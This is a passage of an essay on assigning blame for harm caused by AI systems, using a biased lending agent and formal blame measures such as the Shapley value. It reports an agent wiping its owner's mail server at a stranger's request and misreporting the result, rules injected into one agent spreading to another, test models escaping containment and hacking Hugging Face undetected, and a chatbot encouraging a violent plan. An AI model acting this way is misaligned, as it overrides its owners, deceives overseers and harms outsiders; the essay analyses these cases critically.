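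Tracing is harder to assess because the understanding was divided among several people. The developer's testers knew about the bias but perhaps not that an officer would have only a minute to catch it. The officer was supposed to catch errors but didn't know what to look for. According to *An absurdist ethics of AI*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later argued that we should assess the whole system, including the organisations around the AI, from the developer to the user. On this view, the bank and the developer could do a lot to restore control without changing the agent, by getting the test results to someone with the authority to change the quota.

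People who were never in a position to exercise meaningful control have an excuse, but the lack of control counts against those whose job was to make it possible.

### The developer

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an AI agent as working inside nested instructions. The developer decides what the agent can do and sets its safeguards, and the user then gives it a goal. Developers often plead that they couldn't have predicted what the agent would do with that goal. The loan developer can't say this, because its own tests had shown the bias.

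The developer can say that it disclosed the problem, but it did so in an appendix, which is a poor place for a fact that should decide whether a bank uses the product. Disclosing a defect should let the buyer do something about it. The developer could have put the error rates on the first page, fixed the fault, or refused to sell the agent for lending until it had. We can expect a bank's compliance unit to read the documentation, so the bank may be blameworthy too, but that doesn't explain why the developer chose the appendix. If the developer hoped that nobody would read it, the disclosure makes its conduct look worse.

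Even if every developer in the industry reports defects this way, that doesn't excuse the loan developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American courts often rely on custom to decide whether someone took enough care, but that following a custom isn't enough if the custom is unreasonable. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat that went to sea without a working radio when few tug owners supplied one. Custom is similarly limited as a moral excuse. It can explain why someone overlooked a risk, but the loan developer hadn't overlooked the risk.

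Developers also have to think about how people will misuse their products. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot told him that the plan was wise and that he could do it. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not focus on whether Replika was liable. The developer of a companion app could foresee that some users would confide violent plans to an app that encourages them, even though it could hardly foresee this particular plot.

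The foreseeable misuse of a lending agent is that busy staff will sign its drafts without reading them. A developer that advertised the agent as a way to get through sixty files an hour couldn't complain that the bank had used it that way.

Rejected applicants will rarely have access to a developer's test results. Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts adopt a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence law for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run. Under it, if a model clearly performed less safely than people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The law professor Anat Lior similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data. These rules could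 help victims get compensation, but they wouldn't show what a developer knew, which matters a good deal for blame.

In the loan case, the developer knew when it released the agent that it would wrongly reject qualified people from a particular group, and it did little to make sure that the bank knew. It is therefore to blame for the two hundred refusals, and not just for bad documentation. Within the development firm, this blame belongs to whoever approved the release and chose to disclose the bias in an appendix. A tester who found the bias, reported it and argued for a prominent warning did nothing wrong.

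### The deployer

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to advise businesses on the law. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the chatbot told owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give these answers, but that is a weak excuse for a deployer, because the city chose to use a chatbot for legal advice and could take it offline when the answers turned out to be wrong.

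Farrar reports on a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to treat AI systems roughly as medieval English law treated dogs. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, whose owner must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. A high-risk system with an owner is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. The owner remains responsible in both cases.

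Some deployers have tried to deny responsibility for what their AI systems do. After the chatbot on its website promised a passenger a discount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies could escape responsibility by replacing their staff with machines.

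**Can the deployer leave the checking to users?** A German court considered this defence in a judgment of 28 May 2026. The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two related publishing companies in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary answered yes. It then listed supposed signs of the scam and linked the publisher to dubious firms with which it had no connection, a link that none of the web pages Google cited had made.

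Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the summary was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. It also held that people don't normally escape liability for a false statement just because a reader could have discovered it was false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read nothing else. Besides, a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources.

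The judgment doesn't establish that Google was blameworthy, because the rule applied, as LG München I explains, lets a court order someone to stop an infringement whether or not they were at fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that this was only an interim injunction, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported that Google was set to appeal. But the court also found that Google did not compare the summary with its sources even after the publishers complained on 2 February, although it could easily have done so. This finding bears on blame because the complaint removed an excuse Google might otherwise have had for these summaries, that it couldn't know about every false one.

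The bank's position differs slightly from Google's, because the bank pays the officer to check the drafts, whereas Google's users are members of the public. A deployer can reasonably give an employee this job only if it also gives her the time and information to do it. The court's remark about usefulness applies here too, because much of the bank's gain in speed came from the officer not reading the files, so the bank can't also rely on her having read them.

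The manager is to blame for setting up a review that could not work, whatever he knew about the bias. He needed no technical knowledge to see that nobody can review a loan file in a minute. Even if applicants had been waiting for months, that would not excuse him, because he could have shortened the queue by letting the agent approve the clearest cases and keeping the officer's time for refusals.

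How far he is to blame for the refusals themselves depends on the appendix:

- If he read it and kept the agent running, he knowingly let the bank treat the group unfairly, and he is at least as much to blame as the developer.
- If it was his job to read it and he didn't, he is indirectly to blame, provided that tracing works in such cases.
- If it never reached him, he still should have asked whether anyone had tested the agent for bias, since unfair treatment of protected groups is an obvious risk in lending. This is ordinary negligence, and it is less serious than knowing about the bias and ignoring it.

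The bank also had the approval figures and the power to switch the agent off. If it assigned nobody to compare the figures, that was a management decision, and whoever was in charge of the lending system should answer for it.

### The operator and the moral crumple zone

An operator controls less than the other parties, but she is closest to the harm and her name is often on the form. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and found that people may hold a human responsible who had only limited control over the system's actions. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes a moral crumple zone as one where the human takes the blame and the technological system is protected.

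Operators can also be negligent. One test is to imagine a competent, conscientious person in the operator's place, with the same time, information, training and authority. If that person would probably have prevented the harm, the operator was negligent. If the harm would probably have happened anyway, blaming the operator for it makes her a crumple zone.

The operator has to be compared with a conscientious person, not an average one, because a whole office can be careless. The comparison also has to assume the operator's actual working conditions, not those in the manual. The Therac-25 operator who had grown used to cryptic error messages looks like a moral crumple zone on this test, since a careful replacement would have seen the same messages and had no better way of telling which ones mattered.

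A careful officer in the loan officer's place would also have had one minute per file. She could have caught a few glaring mistakes but not most of the two hundred, and she would not have noticed the pattern. If the refusals were spread over twenty working days of eight hours, she would have signed 9,600 files in that time, and only about one in 48 would have been a wrongful refusal of this kind.

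The manager could object that a conscientious officer would have refused to work at such a pace. That may be asking too much of someone who needs the job, and the bank might have found another officer to sign. But she could at least have told the manager that she couldn't read the files. She would have risked little by doing so, unless he was known to punish complaints.

The officer is somewhat to blame for putting her name to reviews she knew she hadn't done, and for keeping quiet about it. She could foresee that some bad decisions would get through. She is not to blame for the unfair treatment of the group, which she had no realistic way of seeing. If she did complain and the manager ignored her, she is to blame for very little.

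The same officer can be a crumple zone in some cases and negligent in others. Suppose that one quiet afternoon she had ten minutes for each file and still signed everything unread. She is to blame for any mistaken refusal that a proper reading would have caught. She would be more to blame if she had told the agent to be stricter with applicants from certain districts, because she would then have helped shape the drafts she signed.

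Operators at least know that they are working with an AI system for a particular employer. Krook describes a website, RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people for errands. One listing was for someone to bring a Pepsi to the agent's user at a club in Barcelona. An agent could hire a courier for one step of a crime in the same way, and the courier might not know that a crime was involved. Krook ties the courier's liability to what they knew, but also proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risks are common knowledge. Strict liability could easily create new crumple zones, since a courier usually has less control over the plan than anyone else. It would be fairer to ask what a careful courier would have suspected. A careful courier would have no reason to suspect a Pepsi delivery, but would have reason to suspect an anonymous request to leave a bag behind a bank at night.

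### Agents that obey strangers

The loan agent takes instructions only from the bank. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that anyone could talk to. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and wide powers over their own computers, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. In many of the tests, someone other than the owner gave the instructions.

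In one case, an agent wiped its owner's mail server to protect a secret, at a stranger's request. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault: the stranger, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the people who built the software that gave the agent such powers, or the company that trained the model.

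Perhaps nobody was to blame in the laboratory, where everyone had agreed to the experiment. If the same thing happened at a business, a stranger who asked the agent to wipe the server would clearly be to blame, much like someone who talks a new employee into shredding files. A stranger who only wanted a secret kept might be to blame for meddling with someone else's agent, but could hardly have expected it to wipe the server.

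The owner chose to give the agent that much power, so how much they are to blame depends mainly on what they knew. A hobbyist might reasonably assume that an agent obeys only the person who set it up, but the developers have no such excuse. According to Shapira and colleagues, current agents have no reliable way to tell whom they serve and tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent, partly because language models take in instructions and other text together. That makes the problem hard to fix. If developers can't fix it, they should at least make it difficult for an agent to do anything irreversible without its owner's approval, and warn owners who switch that protection off.

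Agents can also influence one another. In another case, an outsider got a set of rules into one agent's memory, and that agent passed them on to a second agent without being asked. The second agent's owner might never have dealt with the outsider. Shapira and colleagues say that responsibility becomes harder to trace in such chains. Weinstock, in Farrar's article, imagines a task spread over thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

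The people who connect the agents can reduce this difficulty by deciding which agents may write to each other's memory and by keeping records that show where an instruction came from. A deployer who does neither is largely to blame if nobody can later tell what went wrong. Connecting agents isn't careless in itself. In the same study, one agent warned another about a suspicious series of requests, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

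### When a developer's own test harms an outsider

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was developer, deployer and operator at once, so it had no customer to blame. No one at OpenAI had intended the break-in. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main American computer-crime statute requires intent, and suggests that negligence may be a better basis for liability.

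OpenAI controlled almost everything that mattered. It chose the tasks, some of which may have been impossible, gave the models a lot of computing time, and ran them without the same safeguards as its public products. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were the intruders until about a week after the break-in.

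OpenAI's best excuse is its claim that the incident was unprecedented, which Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). It also admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification deserves some weight, because warning signs are much easier to spot once the outcome is known. Seven months earlier, the security firm Xbow had seen one of its agents break into a system during a lab test. But Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) suggests that Xbow spoke about this only after OpenAI's disclosure, so the test isn't evidence of what OpenAI should have known.

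Even so, the excuse isn't good enough. Models were already well known to game their tests, and a company testing whether its models can break into computers can foresee that they might break into the wrong one. OpenAI didn't have to foresee that the victim would be Hugging Face, just as someone who fires a rifle near a road doesn't have to know who will drive past. OpenAI therefore seems blameworthy for containing and monitoring the models badly, and indirectly for the break-in.

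Other developers will find it harder to claim that such harm surprised them. By late August, models from at least three firms had breached outside victims' systems during tests, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that repeated incidents could make it easier to argue in court that such harm was foreseeable.

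The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Farrar presents the incident as a version of the "wolf" in the Harvard framework, a dangerous system with no accountable owner, but it looks more like an escaped pit bull, which still has an owner. Calling the agents wolves would give OpenAI an excuse for having lost track of them.

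Blame within the company is harder to assign. A researcher who started the test and relied on monitoring that never raised an alarm may be in much the same position as the loan officer. We would have to ask whether a careful colleague with the same information would have stopped the run, and who decided that the monitoring was good enough.

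## Calculating shares of blame, and whether they must add up to a whole

The loan officer will probably say that the manager is more to blame than she is, and she'll be right. People who say this often also mean that the other person's blame reduces their own. That would follow if there were a fixed amount of blame for the two hundred refusals, so that any blame that fell on the manager or the developer left less for her. People often assume this in everyday talk, as when they speak of "shifting" blame or "spreading it around". Some researchers, mostly computer scientists, have proposed formulas for calculating the shares. What we can learn from those formulas depends partly on whether the assumption is true.

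### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Suppose two strangers each throw a lighted match into a barn full of dry hay at the same moment, and either match alone would have burned it down. If there is a fixed amount of blame for the fire, each gets half. But it would be odd if each were only half as guilty as a lone arsonist, since each did exactly what a lone arsonist does, with the same aim and the same result.

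Michael Zimmerman denied that blame is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. Philosophers who agree with him call this assumption the "pie fallacy". They hold that how responsible people are depends on what they did, what they knew and how their act was connected to the harm. Other people can affect those facts. If the manager threatens to fire the officer, the pressure on her may make her less to blame, but the manager's own blame does not reduce hers.

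The best defence of dividing blame changes the barn example so that the hay is damp and it takes both matches to set it alight. Neither arsonist burned down the barn by himself, so the fire seems only partly due to each of them. Zimmerman rejected this defence too, arguing that a lone arsonist's match also depends on air and dry hay, and nobody thinks that makes him less responsible. Defenders of dividing can reply that air and dry hay are normal background conditions, unlike a second arsonist.

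This reply seems right about causes, but it doesn't show that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. If lightning had supplied the second spark, the arsonist's contribution would have been just as partial, and nobody would have been to blame for the rest. Neither man knew the hay was damp, and each thought his match would be enough, so each may deserve as much blame as a lone arsonist even though he contributed less to the fire.

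The same goes for a mixed team. An officer who signs a bad draft contributes just as much to the refusal whether a human colleague or an AI agent wrote it. A careless colleague would also deserve blame, but that wouldn't reduce the officer's. If the draft came from an AI agent that isn't a moral agent, the officer doesn't take on the blame a colleague would have deserved, so the total can vary from case to case.

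That leaves the question of how to measure partial responsibility. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, noted that this needed further development.

### Counting the changes that would have mattered

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern begin with an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Every voter helped, but no single vote made a difference. They define a voter's "degree of responsibility" as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's own vote made a difference.

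In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before any one voter's switch could change the winner. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, a switch by any of the six winning voters would change the winner, so *k* is 0 and each of them scores 1. The five losing voters score 0 because they didn't contribute to the victory. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly captures how people allocate responsibility.

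These scores don't have to add up to 1, since the six winners' scores in the close election total 6. Even so, the measure can lower an arsonist's score because the other man also threw a match. In the dry barn, each scores 1/2, because his match would have mattered only if the other man had not thrown his. In the damp barn, each scores 1. Defenders of dividing blame say the reverse about the two barns.

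The measure makes sense if we read it as measuring the power to prevent an outcome. Either arsonist could have saved the damp barn by staying at home, but neither could have saved the dry one that way. This difference is real, but it isn't a good reason to blame the arsonists at the dry barn less. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

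They also discuss cases that the measure handles badly. A voter who decides an election 1–0 gets the same score as one of the hundred winners in a 100–99 vote, though the latter may feel that the responsibility is more spread out. In another case, someone dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and someone else dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Intuitively, the person who dumped 900 pounds is more responsible. By the formula both should score 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. (Chockler and Halpern say 1/2, which looks like a slip, but the scores are equal either way.)

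The loan team has the same problem. A wrongful refusal needed both the agent's draft and the officer's signature, so each scores 1. The manager's quota also scores 1 if the officer would have caught the mistake with more time. These scores are useful for showing that changing any one of the three would have helped that applicant, but they don't show who is to blame.

Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure, the degree of blame, to account for what people knew. It is the average of a person's degrees of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example of a firing squad, one of ten marksmen has a rifle with live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0,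 but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If the execution was wrong, a tenth seems low for someone who willingly joined in. The averaging works better when nobody can tell which harms a given fault caused. Chockler and Halpern describe a case in which Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises the chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. His neighbour Glenn then catches one. Of every thirty such colds, twenty would have happened anyway, so Joe's degree of blame for Glenn's is 1/3. If a cold costs Glenn $300, this suggests damages of $100. A refused applicant may be in Glenn's position, because the loan agent presumably makes ordinary mistakes as well as biased ones. She may never learn which kind led to her refusal, but the bank can estimate the probability that it was bias.

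### How much someone raised the chance of harm

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) consider how much a person would have had to give up to act differently, which the earlier measure leaves out. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by sacrificing his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice, but we don't usually blame people for failing to make such a sacrifice.

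Their formula compares what someone did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = (increase in the chance of harm) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The increase counts as zero if the alternative would have been no safer, and the extra cost counts as zero if the alternative would have been no more costly. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes costs matter less. The person's score is the highest result among the alternatives.

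Suppose a qualified applicant from the protected group has a 0.30 chance of being wrongly refused if the officer signs without reading the file, and 0.10 if she checks it properly. Signing unread raises the chance by 0.20. If checking is no burden to her, her score is 0.20. If it means some unpaid overtime, a burden we might put at 25 on a scale where *N* is 100, her score is 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. If it would probably get her fired, a burden of 90, her score is 0.02.

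But if we set *N* at 1,000, the officer who would probably be fired scores 0.182. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how far fear for her job excuses her, because we have to decide that first and then choose an *N* that fits.

The formula's probabilities also depend on a set of beliefs, which need not be the person's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The drug's literature warned about this, but the doctor was too lazy to read it. They think we should use the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading it. A manager who didn't read the developer's appendix is in much the same position, if reading it was his job. But we can't use the formula to determine whether it was his job, so it can't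 settle when ignorance is an excuse.

An advantage of the formula is that it scores particular outcomes. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 chance of dying. Someone who doesn't pull it scores 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it is easy, 0.8 for the sixth. Similarly, the officer's score shouldn't include refusals that would have gone through however carefully she read the files.

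The score isn't quite ordinary blameworthiness, though. In the standard trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula makes this person fully blameworthy for that death, although most people think diverting the trolley was reasonable. They treat intention separately for this reason, and point out that the person meant to save five people, not to kill one. So someone with a justification can have a high score and deserve no blame.

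### Dividing a group's blame

The formula works poorly for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a hundred fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he concludes that his own restraint would achieve nothing, and overfishes too. Each fisherman's score is close to zero, although together they wiped out the fish. Replacing their beliefs with more reasonable ones wouldn't raise the scores, because what they believed was true.

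Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate a score for the whole group first. The score is based on how far the fishermen could have reduced the chance of disaster by working together, discounted for the sacrifices this would have required, including the effort of getting organised. It is low if no two fishermen speak the same language, and high if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

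Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. They treat the members as joining one at a time, and credit each with how much more the group could have reduced the chance of harm once that member joined. Each member's share is the average of their credit over every possible order of joining.

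The loan case shows how this works. The numbers below are invented and give the chance that the team wrongly refuses a qualified applicant from the protected group. The example ignores costs.

| Who acts | Chance of a wrongful refusal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0.30 | 0 |
| The officer checks the file | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The developer corrects the model | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.28 |

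Acting alone, the officer could have cut the chance by 0.20 and the developer by 0.24. These add up to 0.44, which is more than the 0.28 they could have achieved together and more than the original chance of 0.30. If the officer joins first, she gets 0.20, and if she joins second, she gets 0.04, for an average of 0.12. The developer gets 0.24 when first and 0.08 when second, for an average of 0.16. The two averages add up to 0.28.

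The formula is easier to understand with a hundred such applicants, thirty of whom the team wrongly refuses. Only the officer could have prevented four of these refusals, and only the developer could have prevented another eight. Either could have prevented a further sixteen, and nobody could have prevented the last two. The Shapley value assigns the officer her four and the developer its eight, and splits the sixteen equally between them.

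Zimmerman would object to dividing responsibility for the sixteen applicants between the officer and the developer. The officer could have saved every one of them by reading the file, and the developer's failure doesn't change that. On Zimmerman's view, the officer and the developer are each responsible for all sixteen.

### Where the fixed total comes from

Friedenberg and Halpern chose the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets three requirements. Efficiency means that everyone's shares must add up to the group's score. Symmetry means that a person's share can't depend on their name. Strong Monotonicity means that if a person would have made at least as much difference to every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, their share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second.

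The last two are hard to reject. Efficiency assumes that blame comes in a fixed amount, so the formula can't be evidence that it does. With efficiency, each arsonist gets half the blame for the barn, whether the hay is dry or damp.

The same assumption gives an odd result at the bank. If we ignore the developer and suppose that the officer works alone, her share is the full 0.20. Now suppose the manager has every file signed by a second officer too, who doesn't read them either. Either officer could have cut the chance to 0.10 by reading the file, and a second reading would have added nothing. Each now has a share of 0.10, so the first officer's blame has halved because a colleague was equally careless.

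Friedenberg and Halpern discuss an objection from David Cooper, who defended blaming groups. Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a good stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so we can't say how much of it is due to the carrots. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject Efficiency.

Their examples raise a further difficulty. In one, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote against it, each hoping that the others will carry it. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate blame scores for some members, based on each member's beliefs and costs. One member, who would have found it costly to switch her vote, scores about 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a quarter of the cost, scores about 0.120. Even a member who voted yes scores about 0.022, because she could have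 put more pressure on the others.

The group's score also depends on whose beliefs we use to calculate it. It is about 0.390 using the first member's beliefs but 0.157 using those of the member who voted yes. The shares add up to the group's score only if we calculate them all from the same beliefs and costs. If we judge each member by their own beliefs, the seven scores need not add up to any particular total.

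This matters for the loan team because the developer had the test results and the officer did not. We have to judge each of them by what that person believed, since judging both by what the developer knew would be unfair to the officer, and judging both by what she knew would be too kind to the developer. When the shares of blame are based on different beliefs, we have no reason to expect them to add up to a fixed total.

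### Adding the AI system to the calculation

So far the calculation has left out the AI agent. Suppose it could have flagged doubtful cases but didn't. Flagging alone would have reduced the chance of a wrongful refusal from 0.30 to 0.20. Flagging and the officer's check together would have reduced it to 0.08, flagging and the developer's correction to 0.04, and all three to 0.01.

The three can now join in six orders. The officer comes first in two of them and gets 0.20 each time. She gets 0.04 when she joins after only the developer, 0.12 when she joins after only the AI agent, and 0.03 in each of the two orders where she comes last. Her average is 0.62/6, or about 0.103. The same method gives the developer about 0.143 and the AI agent about 0.043.

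The group could now have prevented slightly more harm, 0.29 instead of 0.28. But the AI agent's share exceeds this increase of 0.01 by 0.033, which comes out of the two human parties' shares, although neither of them did anything differently.

We can't use the formula to decide whether the AI agent should have a share. It would calculate a share even for a smoke alarm, if we entered the alarm as a party that could have gone off and didn't. Whether the AI agent can deserve blame depends on whether it is a moral agent, so we have to settle that before we decide whom to include.

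If the agent isn't a moral agent, we shouldn't simply delete it, because somebody decided how it would behave. Suppose that the developer could have switched on the flagging. We can then count flagging as one more thing the developer failed to do, which changes the shares again:

| | AI agent left out | AI agent as a third party | Flagging counted as the developer's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.12 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
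| Developer | 0.16 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| AI agent | none | 0.043 | none |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The developer gets the least blame when the AI agent counts as a third party, and the most when the agent's failure counts as the developer's own. If the manager had switched off the flagging to keep up the pace, he would be the third party instead, and the 0.043 would be his. A company that wanted to look less guilty could therefore give its system the power to raise an alarm, never make sure that it did, and then insist on including the system in the calculation.

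### Sorting errors by whether the AI asked for help

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that the Shapley value tends to blame whoever contributes more to a task. Their own scheme is for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They call an error avoidable if a person working without the AI would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. They then ask whether the AI flagged the case for human help.

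| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | The human who decided |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The scheme rightly looks beyond the person who made the final decision. If an AI is confident about a case and doesn't flag it for review, but gets it wrong when a doctor would have got it right, the doctor who never saw the case isn't to blame. The person who designed the flagging system may well be.

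It is odd, though, to hold the AI and the designer responsible for unflagged errors that flagging would not have prevented. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but answer that a responsible AI should always consider whether human help might reduce the risk. That is a reason to criticise the system for not asking for help, but not to hold anyone responsible for the error itself, which would have happened anyway.

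The treatment of flagged cases is harsher. An inevitable error is, by their definition, beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI. Yet if the AI asked for help, they hold the human responsible for the error, even though somebody who did their best with an impossible case would normally have an excuse.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tried the scheme on chest X-rays. One neural network decided whether a patient had pneumonia, and passed uncertain cases to a stronger network that stood in for a human. The system made 158 errors. Two were inevitable and flagged, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. Under the scheme, the stand-in was responsible for two errors, and the AI and the designer for the other 156, though the stand-in would have made 83 of those too. The scheme gives no way of dividing the 156 between the AI and the designer. If the AI isn't a moral agent, the designer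 is presumably responsible for all of them, but Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't discuss this.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also calculate an overall degree of blameworthiness for using an AI at all, which also depends on what the system is compared with. They define it as how much worse the combined system does than people working without AI. In another test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people marking school essays. The combined marks had an agreement of 0.478 with the official ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They subtracted this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. But this compares the system with a perfect marker, and human markers also disagree with each other.

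The scheme fits the loan team badly. The loan agent sends every draft to the officer, so in effect it flags every case. If she would have made the same mistake at that pace without the agent, the error is inevitable and she is responsible for it. If she would have approved the applicant without the agent's draft, the error is avoidable and she escapes blame, even if she had time to read the draft and signed it unread. The scheme also leaves out the manager.

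### Shares when nobody can guarantee a good outcome

Sometimes harm is possible even if everyone does their best. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving vehicles approaching a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they will crash. A vehicle that brakes may still fail to stop, with a probability of 0.2 for the first vehicle and 0.6 for the second. Even if both brake, there is a 0.12 chance (0.2 × 0.6) that both slide into the junction and crash.

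In fact neither vehicle brakes, so the risk of a crash is 1. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for only the 0.88 that the vehicles could have avoided, and leave the other 0.12 unassigned. To calculate how much difference a vehicle's failure to brake made, they assume that any vehicle not yet in the calculation is trying to avoid the crash.

If the second vehicle brakes, the first one's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.60, an increase of 0.48. If the second doesn't brake, the first one's failure raises it from 0.20 to 1, an increase of 0.80. The average is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24.

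The vehicle with the better grip gets the larger share, because it had a better chance of preventing the crash. This is reasonable if nobody is at fault for the difference in grip. But suppose the second vehicle slides because its owner never replaced its worn tyres. His neglect lowers his vehicle's share, because the calculation starts at the junction, long after he should have replaced the tyres. A bank that trained its officers badly would lower their shares in the same way. To count these failures, we would have to include the owner and the bank as parties, along with their earlier choices.

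For the officer and the developer, Mu and Najib's method again gives 0.12 and 0.16. It leaves out the 0.02 chance of a wrongful refusal that would have remained if both had acted. That seems right, as long as no one could have reduced the chance below 0.02. If the bank could also have hired a second reviewer or given applicants an easy appeal, whoever decided against it is responsible for some of the supposedly unavoidable risk.

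Mu and Najib also show how to calculate what agents would do if they weighed their share of responsibility as well as their reward. A vehicle might then brake even if that made it arrive later. Designers should be careful, because an agent could also reduce its share by leaving someone else with the last chance to prevent harm. A lending agent that passed every difficult file to an overworked officer, for example, might score well on this measure.

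Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility, and related work shows why that caution is sensible. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect two common ways of deciding who is responsible for an outcome. One looks for the agents that caused it, and the other for those that could have prevented it. They prove that, in the models they construct, both methods identify the same groups, provided that everyone else behaves as the model predicts.

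Their example is a car with a distracted driver, a driving assistant and an obstacle detector. The detector notices an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and there is no crash. The detector and the assistant each caused this outcome, and if either had failed, the car would have crashed. But nobody would praise the detector for its conduct, or resent it if it had failed.

### Dividing the bill

Compensation does have a fixed total, because victims shouldn't recover more than they lost. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy each throwing a rock at Ned's bottle, which is worth $100. The rocks hit it at the same time, and either alone would have broken it. American tort law often follows the principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because another also caused the injury. That principle is close to Zimmerman's view, but it doesn't entitle Ned to $200. Under joint and several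 liability, he can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that degrees of blameworthiness matter when the person who paid later tries to recover some of the money from the others. They mention that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to court cases in which the damage each person did depended on what others had done earlier, and found that the results fitted some existing case law.

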